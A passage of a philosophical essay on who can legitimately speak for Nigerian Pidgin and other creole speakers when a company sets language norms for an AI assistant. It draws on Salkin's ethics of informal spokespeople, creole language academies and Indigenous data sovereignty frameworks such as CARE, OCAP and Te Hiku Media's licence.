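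The linguist in Ibadan knows where *mumu* occurs and how its use has changed. She may know less about how a trader feels when a bank's computer uses it, since nobody has studied that. She might gladly explain the word's history but refuse to speak for a hundred million people. No group of speakers has authorised her. The company can only guess whether they would, and if her advice is convenient, it has an interest in guessing that they would. A foreign linguist would also have to meet Salkin's conditions for outsiders. Where oppressors justified their rule by claiming that a people could not govern itself, as colonial governments often did, Salkin holds that outsiders should not speak for that people without deferring to it. The only exception is an outsider who has the group's authorisation and stays in conversation with its members.

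The comedian is an expert at making *mumu* funny, but people come to his shows expecting insults, so he mostly sees those who enjoy them. He is probably willing to act as a spokesperson, but his following authorises him only to entertain. Someone can love his sketches without wanting him to decide how her bank addresses her. If the company chose him because television stations already treat him as the voice of the street, it may be repeating their mistake. Salkin calls this derivative uptake, and adds that it can keep newer voices from emerging.

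Each of the twelve annotators knows how she would take the word, and together they may know more about ordinary use than the comedian does. But they agreed to compare answers, not to represent anybody. The company hired them because they speak Pidgin. If it then assumes that any speaker can report what the rest think, it makes the same assumption that gives rise to the presumption against conferring the role of spokesperson.

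So none of the three meets the conditions, which Salkin admits are difficult. The company can still learn from all of them if it doesn't present them as spokespeople. It can record the linguist's advice as an expert's opinion and the comedian's as one well-informed speaker's. It can report that nine of twelve annotators, all under 35 and living in Lagos, took the word as a tease, so readers can see whom it missed. If it wrote "The community considers it a tease" instead, it would hide this and give the twelve a role they never accepted.

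### What a spokesperson owes

Suppose the linguist says she speaks only for herself, but the company keeps quoting her as the voice of Pidgin speakers. Her influence then gives her some duties to them, even though she never sought it. Salkin holds that these duties grow with influence and are stronger for people who volunteered or who accept personal benefits from the role. People who did not seek the role can often refuse the duties, for instance when the work would be too burdensome or the audience's motives are demeaning, though an urgent need that only they can meet may override the refusal. The better remedy is for the audience to change its behavior. Salkin observes in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* that many audiences ignore such disclaimers, and says they should stop foisting the role on people who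 do not want it.

Salkin uses "democracy within" for representatives' duties to consult the people they speak for, tell them what is said on their behalf, welcome criticism and tolerate dissent. Representatives have to do this as well as their means allow. The organisers in Montgomery could not have interviewed all of the city's roughly 40,000 Black bus riders, so they consulted leaders from different parts of the community, and King drove around on the first morning to see how empty the buses were. The linguist could put the company's question to listeners of a Pidgin radio station and report the answers, including those she disagrees with.

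The other set of duties, "justice without", requires representatives of an oppressed group to use their influence against its oppression. If the company asks the linguist only about *mumu*, this duty may require her to mention that the assistant also misunderstands questions about medicines. When the two sets conflict, Salkin generally puts "democracy within" first, because a good result does not excuse treating people as unable to decide for themselves. She allows exceptions when the group has authorised the representative, has other ways of being heard, or is in desperate need.

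A confidentiality agreement could make several of these duties impossible. Companies often require annotators and consultants to keep unreleased products secret. An annotator who signs such an agreement cannot tell other speakers what she is judging, and one who works alone at home may not know who the other eleven are.

Members can complain about what a spokesperson said, how she came to say it, or the effect of her position. A content complaint might be that the comedian misdescribed Pidgin speakers, or that his advice led to a bad rule. Procedural complaints can be about partiality towards some members, secrecy or failure to consult. Power complaints are about occlusion, where attention goes to the spokesperson instead of the group, and displacement, where the spokesperson takes a place that might have gone to someone more suitable. Salkin cites the journalist George Monbiot, who complained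 that world leaders treated Bono, the Irish singer, as the representative of the African poor and so did not invite the poor to speak. A company with the comedian on its panel may likewise see no need to hear from the trader.

### What only an authorised spokesperson can do

In 1895 the Black educator Booker T. Washington told an audience in Atlanta that the wisest of his race considered it folly to agitate for social equality. Black Americans had not authorised him to give up that demand, but two presidents later sought his advice on race relations. Du Bois, one of his fiercest critics, acknowledged that Washington was the recognised spokesman of ten million people, but complained that white people were only too glad to hear that Black Americans asked for no more than Washington did.

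Washington could make a concession in practice because his audience would act on it. Salkin argues that he could have had the moral power to make one on a group's behalf only if the group had authorised him. This matters whenever a developer wants an agreement rather than advice. If the comedian says that nobody minds *mumu*, the company has some evidence, but it should stop relying on it if enough people turn out to mind. It cannot tell a customer who objects that the comedian has already agreed on her behalf. Nor can the linguist waive other speakers' claims over recordings of their voices.

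A group can authorise a spokesperson without an election. Between 40 and 70 community leaders attended the meeting that discussed the Montgomery boycott, and the 20 or so who stayed to the end backed it. At least 200 volunteers then delivered leaflets. The organisers hoped that 60 percent of Black passengers would stay off the buses on Monday, and almost all of them did. That evening several thousand people stood outside a full church to listen over loudspeakers. Salkin counts these actions as informal authorisation and says that much less would be enough. But she warns against reading silence as consent, because oppressed people often have reason to keep quiet.

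It is hard to imagine an equivalent of the empty buses for *mumu*. Pidgin speakers are many and scattered, and few know that anyone is writing a rule. Some Indigenous peoples have recognised bodies that can negotiate for them, such as Māori iwi organisations, but Pidgin speakers do not. A company can therefore collect good advice about Pidgin for years without getting anyone's agreement.

### Whether the spokesperson should be a member

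The political scientist Jane Mansbridge took up this question for legislatures in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women? A Contingent "Yes"* (1999). She used the term "descriptive representatives" for those who share the background or experience of the people they represent. She thought their advantages outweighed their disadvantages in certain circumstances, including when a history of mistrust makes people reluctant to talk to outsiders and when a group has not yet formed clear positions on its interests. In the second case, someone with the relevant experience is more likely to notice an interest that nobody has put on the agenda.

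Both circumstances apply to the assistant. People who were punished at school for speaking Pidgin may not be frank with a company's researcher from abroad, and speakers have had little time to form a view about machines that tease. But Mansbridge warned that resemblance can mislead people into thinking a representative serves their interests when she does not. The comedian sounds like his audience, which may make his advice seem better founded than it is.

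Salkin accepts many of the reasons for preferring members, but lists five situations in which an outsider may be acceptable or even better. Members may have no access to the forum, find the work too burdensome, face an audience that will not believe them, ask for an outsider, or be in danger if they reveal that they belong to the group. The danger could apply to Romani speakers in a country where being identified as Roma invites attack. Disbelief is an awkward reason for using an outsider when the developer is the audience. If the developer trusts a professor's account of Pidgin more than a trader's for no good reason, it should listen to the trader.

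### When the company picks and pays the spokesperson

Malcolm X complained in 1963 that most spokesmen on the race problem had no Black following, and that white people had put them in their positions. Salkin collects this and other objections to relying on informal representatives at all. Without elections, a group can neither authorise nor remove them. They tend to be better off than the people they speak for, and make a divided group look united. The civil rights organiser Ella Baker criticised the ministers who led the Southern Christian Leadership Conference for concentrating on the ballot box and public accommodations while ignoring sharecroppers who could barely afford a bus fare. These faults are worst when an oppressed group has nobody else to speak for it, because the group is then at its representative's mercy.

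Salkin argues that informal representation is dangerous but can be made acceptable. Regular consultation corrects errors, and openness and criticism return some of the representative's power to the group. Representatives can also keep the group from depending on them by training their own rivals. Because informal representatives, unlike seats in a legislature, are not limited in number, a sharecropper's spokesperson can contradict a minister. Where feasible and useful, the group can make the arrangement more formal, as workers do when they form a union and elect someone to deal with the boss.

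Without an imperfect spokesperson, a community often has no one to speak for it at all. Smith and colleagues describe a study that tested how chatbots give financial advice to AAE speakers. One of its test sentences began "I be makin' a purchase" and later mentioned "i's credit card". Almost any AAE speaker could have correctly told the researchers, without a mandate from anyone else, that this was a caricature.

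The reply is a persuasive defence of people like King, but it assumes that spokespeople are free to answer to the group. A company that picks and pays them can take away much of that freedom, because it decides who gets the role, what they may discuss and how long they stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes fiscal accountability, in which whoever provides the money can punish misconduct by withholding it. The linguist is accountable in this way only to the company. Under Salkin's duties, the linguist should welcome criticism from Pidgin speakers, but those duties don't protect her if she passes it on and loses her contract.

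In her later work, Mansbridge distinguishes controlling representatives through sanctions from selecting people who already want what the represented want and therefore need less watching. A selected representative still has to explain herself to the people she represents, ideally in a two-way conversation. This works well if the group selects her, but when the company does, the same mechanism produces a spokesperson who sincerely shares the company's aims. She need not be corrupt, and she may never realize that she was chosen because she shares those aims.

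Payment is the smaller problem. A company that asked for free advice would hear mainly from people who could afford to give it. In Germany, works council members draw their wages from the employer, but their colleagues elect them and the law makes them hard to dismiss. If Pidgin broadcasters', teachers' and traders' associations chose the advisers, and the company paid them a fixed fee whatever they said, most of the objection to paying them would disappear. The advisers would also need permission to publish the company's questions and their own answers. The associations would not owe their position to the company, though they would not represent all Pidgin speakers.

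In Montgomery, the mayor's false settlement failed because the riders had their own leaders and could stay off the buses. Pidgin speakers have no comparable way to expose a spokesperson who merely suits the company, so Salkin's reply does not hold for one the company has picked alone and in private. The company could object that it wants the truth, since insulting its customers costs money. That motive is a real safeguard when the question is whether *mumu* offends people who can take their accounts elsewhere. It is much weaker when the honest answer would be expensive, for instance if speakers want the company to delete their recordings.

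An invented example shows how much an expert's opinion loses as evidence when a company picks her for it. Suppose that seven in ten qualified linguists would call *mumu* harmless if it were harmless, and three in ten would still do so if it were hurtful. If one linguist chosen at random calls it harmless, her opinion favours harmlessness by 7 to 3. Now suppose the company consults five linguists, who judge independently, and hires one who calls the word harmless. It would find such a linguist 83 percent of the time if the word were hurtful, and almost always if it were harmless, so her opinion favours harmlessness by only about 6 to 5. But if all five call the word hurtful when the company hoped for the opposite, their opinions favour hurtfulness by nearly 70 to 1.

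## Language planning: academies, councils and informal standards

A company that picks its own adviser on Nigerian Pidgin cannot treat her agreement as the speakers' agreement. If Pidgin had an established academy, the company could take its question about *mumu* to people it had not chosen. Speakers of several creoles and minority languages have founded such bodies or tried to, with very different results.

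### From dialect to standard language

*Dialect, Language, Nation* (Haugen, 1966) describes four steps by which a dialect becomes a standard language. People select a norm, such as the speech of the capital. They codify it in dictionaries, grammars and spelling rules, which reduce variation in its form. They elaborate it by extending its uses to law, science and government. Finally, enough people must accept it, though a small, influential group may be sufficient. Haugen thought selection could force embarrassing decisions, because choosing one group's speech gives that group "a headstart in the race for power and position". Where an elite already had its own way of speaking, he expected the elite's speech to become the norm almost inevitably.

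Planners also distinguish between a language's form, its status and its teaching. For Nigerian Pidgin, agreeing on a spelling would be corpus planning, admitting Pidgin to the National Assembly would be status planning, and training teachers to teach it would be acquisition planning. A body can have authority over one of these and none over the others. For example, linguists can design a spelling that courts won't use, and a parliament can make a language official before there is an agreed way to write it.

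Planners have least control over acceptance. In *Dialect, language, nation*, a review of Haugen's model after fifty years, Joseph, Rutten and Vosters (2020) recount that he later renamed this step "propagation" and then "implementation", partly so that all four terms would describe things planners do. The new names suit a ministry, but they leave out whether speakers accept a rule, which is what a developer most needs to know. A company can implement a rule about *mumu* on every phone in Lagos even if no speakers accept it.

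Speech communities sometimes accept standards set by governments. Joseph and colleagues describe a study of the Netherlands, where the state introduced an official spelling for schools around 1800 and writers largely adopted it. Standards can also develop without planning. One historian of German argues that its spelling became more uniform in the sixteenth century mainly because of changes in printing.

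### A Haitian academy that came after the standard

Haiti's 1987 constitution called for an academy to "fix" the Creole language and help it develop. The law creating the academy appeared only in April 2014, and by then people whom nobody had appointed to do it had done much of that work. Valdman (2015), in *L'Akademi Kreyòl Ayisyen et la standardisation du créole haïtien*, credits an Anglican pastor who translated the Bible and the founders of two church monthlies, one of them a Belgian priest. Because they wanted the majority to be able to read, they chose the speech of people around Port-au-Prince who knew only Creole over *kreyòl swa*, the variety of the bilingual minority that held most of the power.

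This is an exception to Haugen's expectation about elites, perhaps because the Haitian elite already had French for its own writing. It also supports Lodge's view, in *Acceptance*, that the line between selecting a norm and accepting it is rather artificial. The editors picked a variety, other writers followed them, and no one formally decided anything until 1979, when the government made one of three competing spelling systems official. The Creole Bible did not adopt the general principles of that spelling until a new edition in 1999.

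Organisations that already worked with Creole campaigned for the academy. HaitiLibre's *The Academy of Haitian Creole* names five members of the action committee: the State University, the state literacy office, the national press, the Catholic monthly *Bon Nouvèl* and a confederation of Vodou practitioners. The presidency, the university and a steering committee then announced the first 33 academicians. HaitiLibre's *Inauguration of the members of the Academy of Haitian Creole* (2014) lists each of them with an organisation, and four of the five action committee members are among those organisations. The general public did not vote on the academicians. Twenty-five of the 33 are listed as teachers or educators, which makes the academy a sensible group to consult about a school dictionary, but none is listed as a farmer or market trader.

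Some of them also had to overcome doubts among other Creole writers. Védrine (2009) had questioned the project in *Does Haiti really need a Creole Academy?* In 2015 the academy made an agreement with the education ministry, which MIT News described as the first between the two. The academy's first resolution, in 2017, dealt with spelling. Renauld Govain, dean of applied linguistics at the State University, objected that the resolution confused spelling with the alphabet.

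A small spelling rule can affect tone. The Creole pronoun for "he", "she" or "it" has a full form, *li*, and a short form, *l*. In one issue of *Bon Nouvèl*, Valdman found that a serious article about language and identity used *li* in all seven places where either would do, while a funny story used *l* in all four. If the academy required *li* everywhere, writers would lose one way of sounding relaxed. Valdman, who worked in Indiana, adds that foreign observers should not make such decisions.

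Creole is still not fully accepted in Haitian schools, and a better spelling rule would not change that. Most Haitians speak only Creole, as *Politique linguistique dans l'éducation en Haïti* notes, and it has been an official language since 1987. Yet in 2025 the academy's president, Rosilia François Corneille, was still denouncing schools that punish pupils for speaking it, according to Le Nouvelliste's *Haitian Creole Academy marks International Mother Language Day*.

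### Papiamento, Jamaican and Kwéyòl

Papiamento, the creole of Aruba, Curaçao and Bonaire, has two official spellings. In 1976, after experts had drawn up proposals, Aruba's government adopted a system close to Spanish spelling, and Curaçao's adopted one based on sounds, which Bonaire also uses. The word for "house" is spelled *cas* in Aruba and *kas* in Curaçao, where the language itself is called *Papiamentu*. Schools on each island teach the local system, though people are less consistent in private messages. The arrangement works because each spelling has its own territory and Arubans lose very little if people in Curaçao spell words differently.

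Linguists in Jamaica have had more success promoting the idea that Jamaican is a language than promoting a standard spelling for it. After a parliamentary committee discussed protection against linguistic discrimination, the University of the West Indies set up the Jamaican Language Unit in 2002, staffed by academics it appoints. They promoted a revised version of a spelling system that the linguist Frederic Cassidy had devised decades earlier, in which "Jamaican" becomes *Jamiekan*. The Bible Society used it for a New Testament in 2012, but most Jamaicans still adapt English spelling when they text. Yet in the unit's own 2005 survey of 1,000 people, about seven in ten supported making Jamaican an official language alongside English.

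Jamaicans were still arguing about that status in 2026. Nekeisha Burchell, the opposition's spokesperson on culture, included a few lines of Jamaican in her first major speech on her portfolio in Parliament, and the reaction reached broadcasters and newspapers in Britain and Canada. In *Permission to chat*, Burchell (2026) agrees that children must master English, but asks why the language most Jamaicans speak struggles to be accepted in formal settings. She describes herself as a "cultural translator" between Parliament and the people. Her complaint is about where people may speak Jamaican, so a standard spelling would not resolve it.

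The columnist Earl Bousquet, in The Voice St. Lucia's *Time for a National Conversation on Kwéyòl* (2026), writes that Kwéyòl, Saint Lucia's French-based creole, now has dictionaries, university courses and an app for visitors, but that young people, who are the majority, speak and understand it less. The Folk Research Centre, which has promoted Kwéyòl for decades, lacks staff and money, and International Creole Day, 28 October, was an ordinary working day. These are one columnist's impressions, but they suggest that the centre's staff could tell a developer a good deal about how older people use Kwéyòl, and perhaps much less about whether a teenager would find a machine's Kwéyòl mocking.

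### An academy for Nigerian Pidgin, and an alphabet for Romani

Nigerian Pidgin nearly acquired an academy. At a 2009 conference at the University of Ibadan, scholars and other supporters of the language agreed to call it *Naijá* and proposed an academy, the Naija Languej Akedemi. Linguists connected with the project then published a spelling guide. The participants had appointed themselves, and no government gave their decisions legal force. Neither the name nor the spelling has won general acceptance. Similarly, enthusiasts in Guadeloupe founded a creole academy in the 1950s to produce a dictionary, which they never finished, according to *Projet d'une « Académie créole »*.

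The BBC's Pidgin service, which began in 2017, probably has more influence on written Pidgin than the academy does. It uses spellings closer to English, and its journalists must choose how to write Pidgin every day, whether or not a standard exists. But readers did not appoint its editors either, and its usage differs from Naija. A developer may reasonably copy the service's spelling for a news summary. A word's appearance on the BBC is weaker evidence that a bank's assistant may call someone by that word.

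Romani speakers have tried to agree on a common alphabet across borders. In 1990 a language commission at the World Romani Congress in Poland endorsed one developed largely by the linguist Marcel Courthiade. A few of its letters stand for endings that dialects pronounce differently, so that everyone could write the same word and read it aloud in their own way. The delegates came from Romani organisations in many countries, but most Roma had no part in choosing them. Romania adopted a form of the alphabet for its schools. Elsewhere, many people write Romani with the letters and conventions of the local majority language.

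A state can give an academy legal authority, but only within its borders. The Generalitat de Catalonha's *Decrèt 12/2014* (2014) made an institute the official authority on Occitan, which Catalonia recognises in the Val d'Aran in the Pyrenees. Most Occitan speakers live in France, where the decree has no force. For Romani, any one state's decree would leave out an even larger share of speakers. In *The Future of Romani* (2005), the linguist Yaron Matras argued for accepting several written forms instead of waiting for everyone to agree on one.

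### From spelling to jokes

If the academy in Ibadan had succeeded and every Nigerian newspaper used its spelling, its members could tell the company how to write *mumu*. They would need a different kind of authority to say whether the assistant should use the word.

A spelling is useful mainly because other people use it too. Two groups of Pidgin writers might prefer different systems. Suppose each person gains 10 points if everybody writes the same way and another 2 if she writes the way she prefers. With a single spelling, the winners would get 12 and the losers 10, but if each group kept its own, everyone would get only 2. Even the losers are better off with a ruling, and the ruling becomes correct once people follow it. A ruling that a joke is harmless doesn't benefit the people the joke demeans, and it doesn't become correct when others follow it. Those people were hurt before the ruling,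 and the more people act on it, the more often they hear the joke.

An academy can still influence what counts as an insult. If its dictionary labels a word as contemptuous and schools teach from the dictionary, people may come to hear the word that way. But that takes years, and until then the label is only evidence of how people use the word. The company can treat it as expert advice, like the linguist's.

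Haugen's four steps become harder to carry out when the norm concerns harm:

| Step | For a spelling | For a norm about insults |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Whose pronunciation to write down | Whose reaction counts when people disagree |
| Codification | A word list and rules | Examples that include who is speaking to whom |
| Elaboration | Use in textbooks and courts | Use in new settings, such as a bank's computer |
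| Acceptance | People write that way | The people the words target agree that the norm protects them |

Academies are weakest in the last row. In many of them, including the Tahitian Academy, the existing members elect new ones. That may be a good way to find people who know grammar, but it gives no power to a gay Pidgin speaker who thinks the members have misjudged a joke about him.

Enforcement differs as well. Someone who ignores an academy's spelling may look uneducated, but people can still read her message. If a developer turns the academy's opinion into a filter, the filter may block her message. The academy would then have a new power over ordinary conversation, and its members might not know it.

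To earn a say about harm, an academy would first need speakers to authorise it to consider the question. Haiti's constitution asks the academy to fix the language but does not mention harm. The academy would also need members from the groups that the jokes are about, and it would have to publish its reasons and reconsider when those groups objected. The Haitian academy had some of this representation for jokes about Vodou, since its founding members included Max Beauvoir of the Vodou confederation. He could have told his colleagues which of those jokes were contemptuous, though he would have been one of 33 members, several of them clergy.

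Where nearly everybody speaks the creole, an elected parliament may have a better claim than the linguists to define harm. Jamaican legislators already make law on threats and defamation, and voters can remove them, unlike the staff of the Jamaican Language Unit. But most Jamaicans in London or Toronto have no vote in Jamaican elections, and a parliament can side with a majority that enjoys demeaning a minority. A developer would have good reason to follow parliament's ruling within Jamaica, but much less reason to apply it to a model that produces Jamaican for users worldwide.

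### The Spanish academy and the technology companies

The Real Academia Española, founded in 1713, has far more recognition than any creole academy, and its leaders want technology companies to follow it. In 2023 it admitted its first specialist in artificial intelligence, Asunción Gómez Pérez. Its president, Santiago Muñoz Machado, gave the formal reply to her speech himself, which no president had done for ninety years. *Language in the age of AI technology* (Erdocia, Schneider and Migge, 2025) analyses this reply along with a few reports, web pages and news items.

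Muñoz Machado acknowledged that the academy cannot punish anyone. He called its rules a "soft law" that people must follow if they want to count as literate members of a Spanish-speaking community. In his view, technology companies have come to regulate a language that belongs to its speakers, and may impose usages that humans do not share. He complained that some automatic correction systems ignore almost a fifth of the words in the academy's dictionary. He also feared that models would create "digital dialects" by giving too much weight to the usage of particular regions or programmers.

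The academy has made agreements with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Twitter and Facebook to align their products with its standards, and it plans to certify the quality of Spanish in digital systems. It therefore has the kind of access to developers that Pidgin speakers lack.

Erdocia and colleagues argue that the academy presents itself as the natural representative of Spanish speakers while reinforcing its own position. It belongs to an association of 23 academies, but it keeps Madrid at the centre by dealing with the companies and managing European money for the work. Most of its members are men, and it admitted no women until 1978. Muñoz Machado claims that society itself rejects incorrect Spanish. That may be true in examinations, but nobody has shown that users would reject a chatbot for departing from the standard. The study examines what the academy's leaders say, so it cannot show how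 much the companies changed their models or how many speakers wanted them to.

The academy's dictionary is a good test of whether its authority over Spanish extends to harm. Erdocia and colleagues mention a Twitter dispute about the dictionary's definitions of gender-related words, and report that the academy has changed some entries, possibly in response to such debates. A clearer case is *gitano*, the Spanish word for a Roma person. The 2014 edition gave *trapacero*, a swindler, as one of the meanings of *gitano*. Roma organisations protested, and in 2015 the academy added a note that this use is offensive or discriminatory. It kept the meaning because some people use the word that way.

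The academicians were entitled to record that usage, and they probably knew its history better than the protesters did. But the protesters recognised that an entry without a warning could make the slur look like an ordinary fact about them. A developer that trusted the academy as Spain's highest authority on words and trained a model on the 2014 entry would have included the insult without the protesters' objection to it. The developer can ask the academy about standard spelling, but it also has to ask Roma before deciding how a model should use *gitano*.

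### New outsiders

Standardising a stigmatised variety can create a new group of people who are considered to speak it wrongly. Wolfram, Charity Hudley and Valdés (2023), in *Language & Social Justice in the United States*, observe that standard norms are based on socially dominant speakers, and that people whom these norms stigmatise often adopt them. A creole academy can repeat this on a smaller scale. The Haitian standard includes few distinctive regional features, so a child from the north who used to make mistakes only in French may now be judged to make them in Creole as well.

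That is a drawback, but having no standard has drawbacks too. Publishers need some spelling for textbooks, and Haitians who know only Creole had the most to gain from being able to read their own language. The objection is more persuasive against enforcing a standard everywhere than against having one. Norwegians have long made this distinction, with two official ways of writing Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk, but no authorised way of speaking it. Sandøy explains in *Language culture in Norway* that opponents of a single authorised variety feared it would privilege one social group and encourage intolerance of the others.

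In the 1980s the linguist Jean-Baptiste Marcellesi proposed treating Corsican as a polynomic language, meaning one whose speakers recognise several forms as the same language and rank none above the rest. "Beautiful" is *bellu* in northern Corsica and *beddu* in the south, and under his proposal a teacher should mark both correct. This goes further than Papiamento's two spellings, which are used on different islands, because it accepts both forms in the same classroom.

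This tolerance has limits. The anthropologist Alexandra Jaffe, who studied Corsican schools, found that people who welcomed another region's form could still object to one that sounded French. Young people who grow up speaking mostly French are the most likely to use such forms. Someone still has to decide which variants are Corsican and which are mistakes, so even a polynomic standard excludes some speakers, though perhaps fewer than an ordinary one.

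### Several norms in one model

A developer could fairly easily apply the polynomic idea to linguistic form. The assistant in Lagos would understand Pidgin in any common spelling and would not correct BBC forms into Naija or the reverse. If a user wanted replies in Pidgin, it would write in a form close to hers. This would also suit the Pidgin speakers who told researchers that they did not want a spell-checker. The developer would label BBC and Naija text separately and have users of each form judge the answers written in it.

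Norms about harm are more difficult because they can require opposite actions. A teacher can accept both *bellu* and *beddu*, but a filter cannot both deliver a message and block it. The company could deliver a user's message if any recognised group of speakers considers it ordinary, but stop the assistant from using an expression if any such group finds it demeaning. Friends could then call each other *mumu*, but the bank's assistant could not use the word for a customer.

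For *mumu* this seems a sensible starting point, since a bank has little need to tease its customers. As a general policy it has two problems. An abuser could cite the most permissive group's norms as a defence, and the assistant would lose more of its vocabulary with every group the company recognised. If five groups each objected to a tenth of its informal expressions, independently of one another, only 59 percent would remain ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). The assistant might then speak a stiff Pidgin that nobody uses, or switch to standard English.

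The polynomic idea also assumes that the different forms are equally good, which is true of *bellu* and *beddu* but may not be true of two views about a joke. If the company ranked neither view of the joke about gay men above the other, the filter would let the joke through. To block it, the company would need a reason from outside the polynomic idea.

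## Indigenous data sovereignty and whether its authority carries over

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them, including recordings and texts in their languages. A Māori radio station owned by five tribes relies on this claim to control its recordings of elders in the far north of New Zealand. A company that wants the recordings has to ask the station, which can refuse. Nobody in Lagos has similar authority to stop the company from using Nigerian Pidgin. Some writers want to extend Indigenous data sovereignty, which gives more authority than an academy has over spelling, to speakers of dialects and creoles.

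### CARE and OCAP

The open-data movement asks researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, or FAIR. According to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, FAIR encourages sharing but ignores history and differences in power. In November 2018 a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, therefore drafted four principles to go with it, which first appeared formally in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020):

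- Collective benefit: a people should gain from the use of its data, for example through better services.
- Authority to control: the people decides, through its own institutions, who may use the data and for what.
- Responsibility: those who handle the data must be able to show the people how their work serves it.
- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including later uses that nobody planned.

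First Nations in Canada use an older set of principles called OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. A First Nation owns information about itself collectively, much as a person has a claim to her own medical file. It controls research about itself from planning to publication, has access to the data wherever they are kept, and physically possesses them where possible. Possession helps it enforce the other principles, because whoever runs the server can cut off a user who breaks the terms. The education researcher Stephen Downes describes OCAP as creating a separate sphere of data management outside the Crown's jurisdiction, and suggests that cultures and societies in general might consider the model.

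Much of CARE would suit Nigerian Pidgin unchanged. The company can make sure that Pidgin speakers benefit from its assistant, explain what it does with their recordings and put their wellbeing first, even though they have no organisation. But CARE's authority to control, like nearly everything in OCAP, requires someone to exercise it.

### Peoples, treaties and the UN Declaration

Indigenous peoples base this authority on being peoples, meaning political communities that governed themselves before colonial states took over their land. Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network, traces Māori rights in data to their inherent rights as an Indigenous people and their relationship with land and water, in a definition that appears in MWC's *Data Sovereignty // Māori Data Sovereignty*. On this view, treaties confirm these rights but did not create them. Katharina Ruckstuhl uses the term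 *datum nullius* for the modern counterpart of *terra nullius*, the doctrine that land belonged to no one and was free to take.

In 1840 Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which upholds Māori authority over their *taonga*, or treasures. New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as one of these. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that people increasingly regard data as a taonga too.

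The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, covers Indigenous peoples everywhere, though it does not bind states as a treaty would. Article 31 gives them the right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property over it. They may also choose their representatives by their own procedures (Article 18) and determine their own membership (Article 33), but Pidgin speakers have no agreed way of doing either.

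### Te Hiku Media and its licence

Te Hiku Media started in December 1990 as a radio station in Kaitaia. It belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. The government had suppressed the Māori language for decades, and the tribes set up the station to revive it. Over the years, staff built an archive of thousands of hours by interviewing elders who were native speakers and recording community meetings.

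*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) recounts how the station met elders and other native speakers in May 2013 at a *marae*, a communal meeting place. They passed two resolutions that directed the station towards digital media and confirmed its purpose of passing on Māori as people speak it in the Far North. The next year the station put its material online, partly because 84 percent of the local tribes' members live outside the region. Transcribing the archive by hand was very slow, so in 2018 it used a public grant to build software that recognises spoken Māori. It could then transcribe its elders' speech without relying on another company's programs.

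Te Hiku Media regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and the station's Kaitiakitanga License puts the data, and any tools made from them, under Māori custom. Benefits have to go back to the people the data came from. Te Hiku's pronunciation app, Rongo, processes recordings on the user's own phone. If a user chooses to share a recording, Te Hiku becomes its guardian under the licence and may use it to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation.

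Outside organisations that want to use the speech software must sign a binding agreement. Kukutai reports that they may not use it for surveillance or tracking, to build collections of Māori text or speech, to mine Māori data, or for anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Whoever submits a recording for processing remains its guardian under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*. A tribe in the south can therefore have recordings of its elders transcribed without giving up guardianship of them to Te Hiku Media in the north.

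These terms have authority because the tribes back them. A member of Te Rarawa who thinks the station has misused her grandfather's interview can complain to the station, and then to the trustees who represent her tribe. The tribes existed long before the station and would survive its closure.

### What the licence cannot stop

The agreement binds only those who sign it, so it does not cover a company that finds Māori audio elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on more than a thousand hours of web audio labelled as Māori. Copyright helps a little, but it protects particular recordings rather than a language. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She thinks the best defence may be Māori communities themselves.

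Some protections rely on persuasion. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have attached digital labels to the Library of Congress's 1890 wax-cylinder recordings of their ancestors. The labels state the tribe's conditions for using the recordings. No court would enforce these conditions, but they give willing researchers specific terms to follow. A Pidgin radio station could label its recordings too, but its labels would not come from a government representing the speakers, as researchers know the Passamaquoddy labels do.

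Public bodies may also recognise such terms voluntarily. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, a New Zealand government lab made the Kaitiakitanga licence its default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. The lab needed permission because even reusing the licence's wording requires Te Hiku's approval.

### The iwi leaders' safeguards

On 30 October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of a national iwi leaders' group on data, published a framework for AI. According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), it calls for regular monitoring for bias, clear accountability, and the ability to change or leave a system if prejudice and stereotyping emerge. It also recommends an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that government agencies use. The leaders urged agencies to adopt the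 framework but could not compel them to.

Unlike Te Hiku's licence, these safeguards apply to how a system treats Māori, whatever data it was trained on, so they would cover a model that stereotypes Māori even if it had never used a Māori archive.

In June 2026 the same organisation launched Te Pā Tūwatawata, a storage network independent of government sites. Mathieson (2026), in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*, reports that only the Māori who deposit data hold the keys to decrypt it. This gives tribes possession in OCAP's sense, which protects their data without relying on a court.

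Encryption is of little use for data that someone else already holds. Brown, West and colleagues (2026), in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, point out that New Zealand's universities cannot track the Māori research data in their own systems, so they do not know how much they have. Data must be findable before anyone can govern them. Brown and colleagues want universities to label such data and to recognise Māori authority over them at the appropriate level, which may be an iwi or one of its constituent groups, called *hapū*. They add that sovereignty over these data is an exclusive right of Māori, which a university can support but never possess.

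### An argument for extending the authority

Several writers think that communities without tribes or treaties should have something similar. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, holds that CARE's principles "translate well" to dialect communities that face similar worries about extraction and loss of control. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, adapt Te Mana Raraunga's definition of Māori data to define an African dataset. To reach a conclusion about harm, the argument needs roughly four premises:

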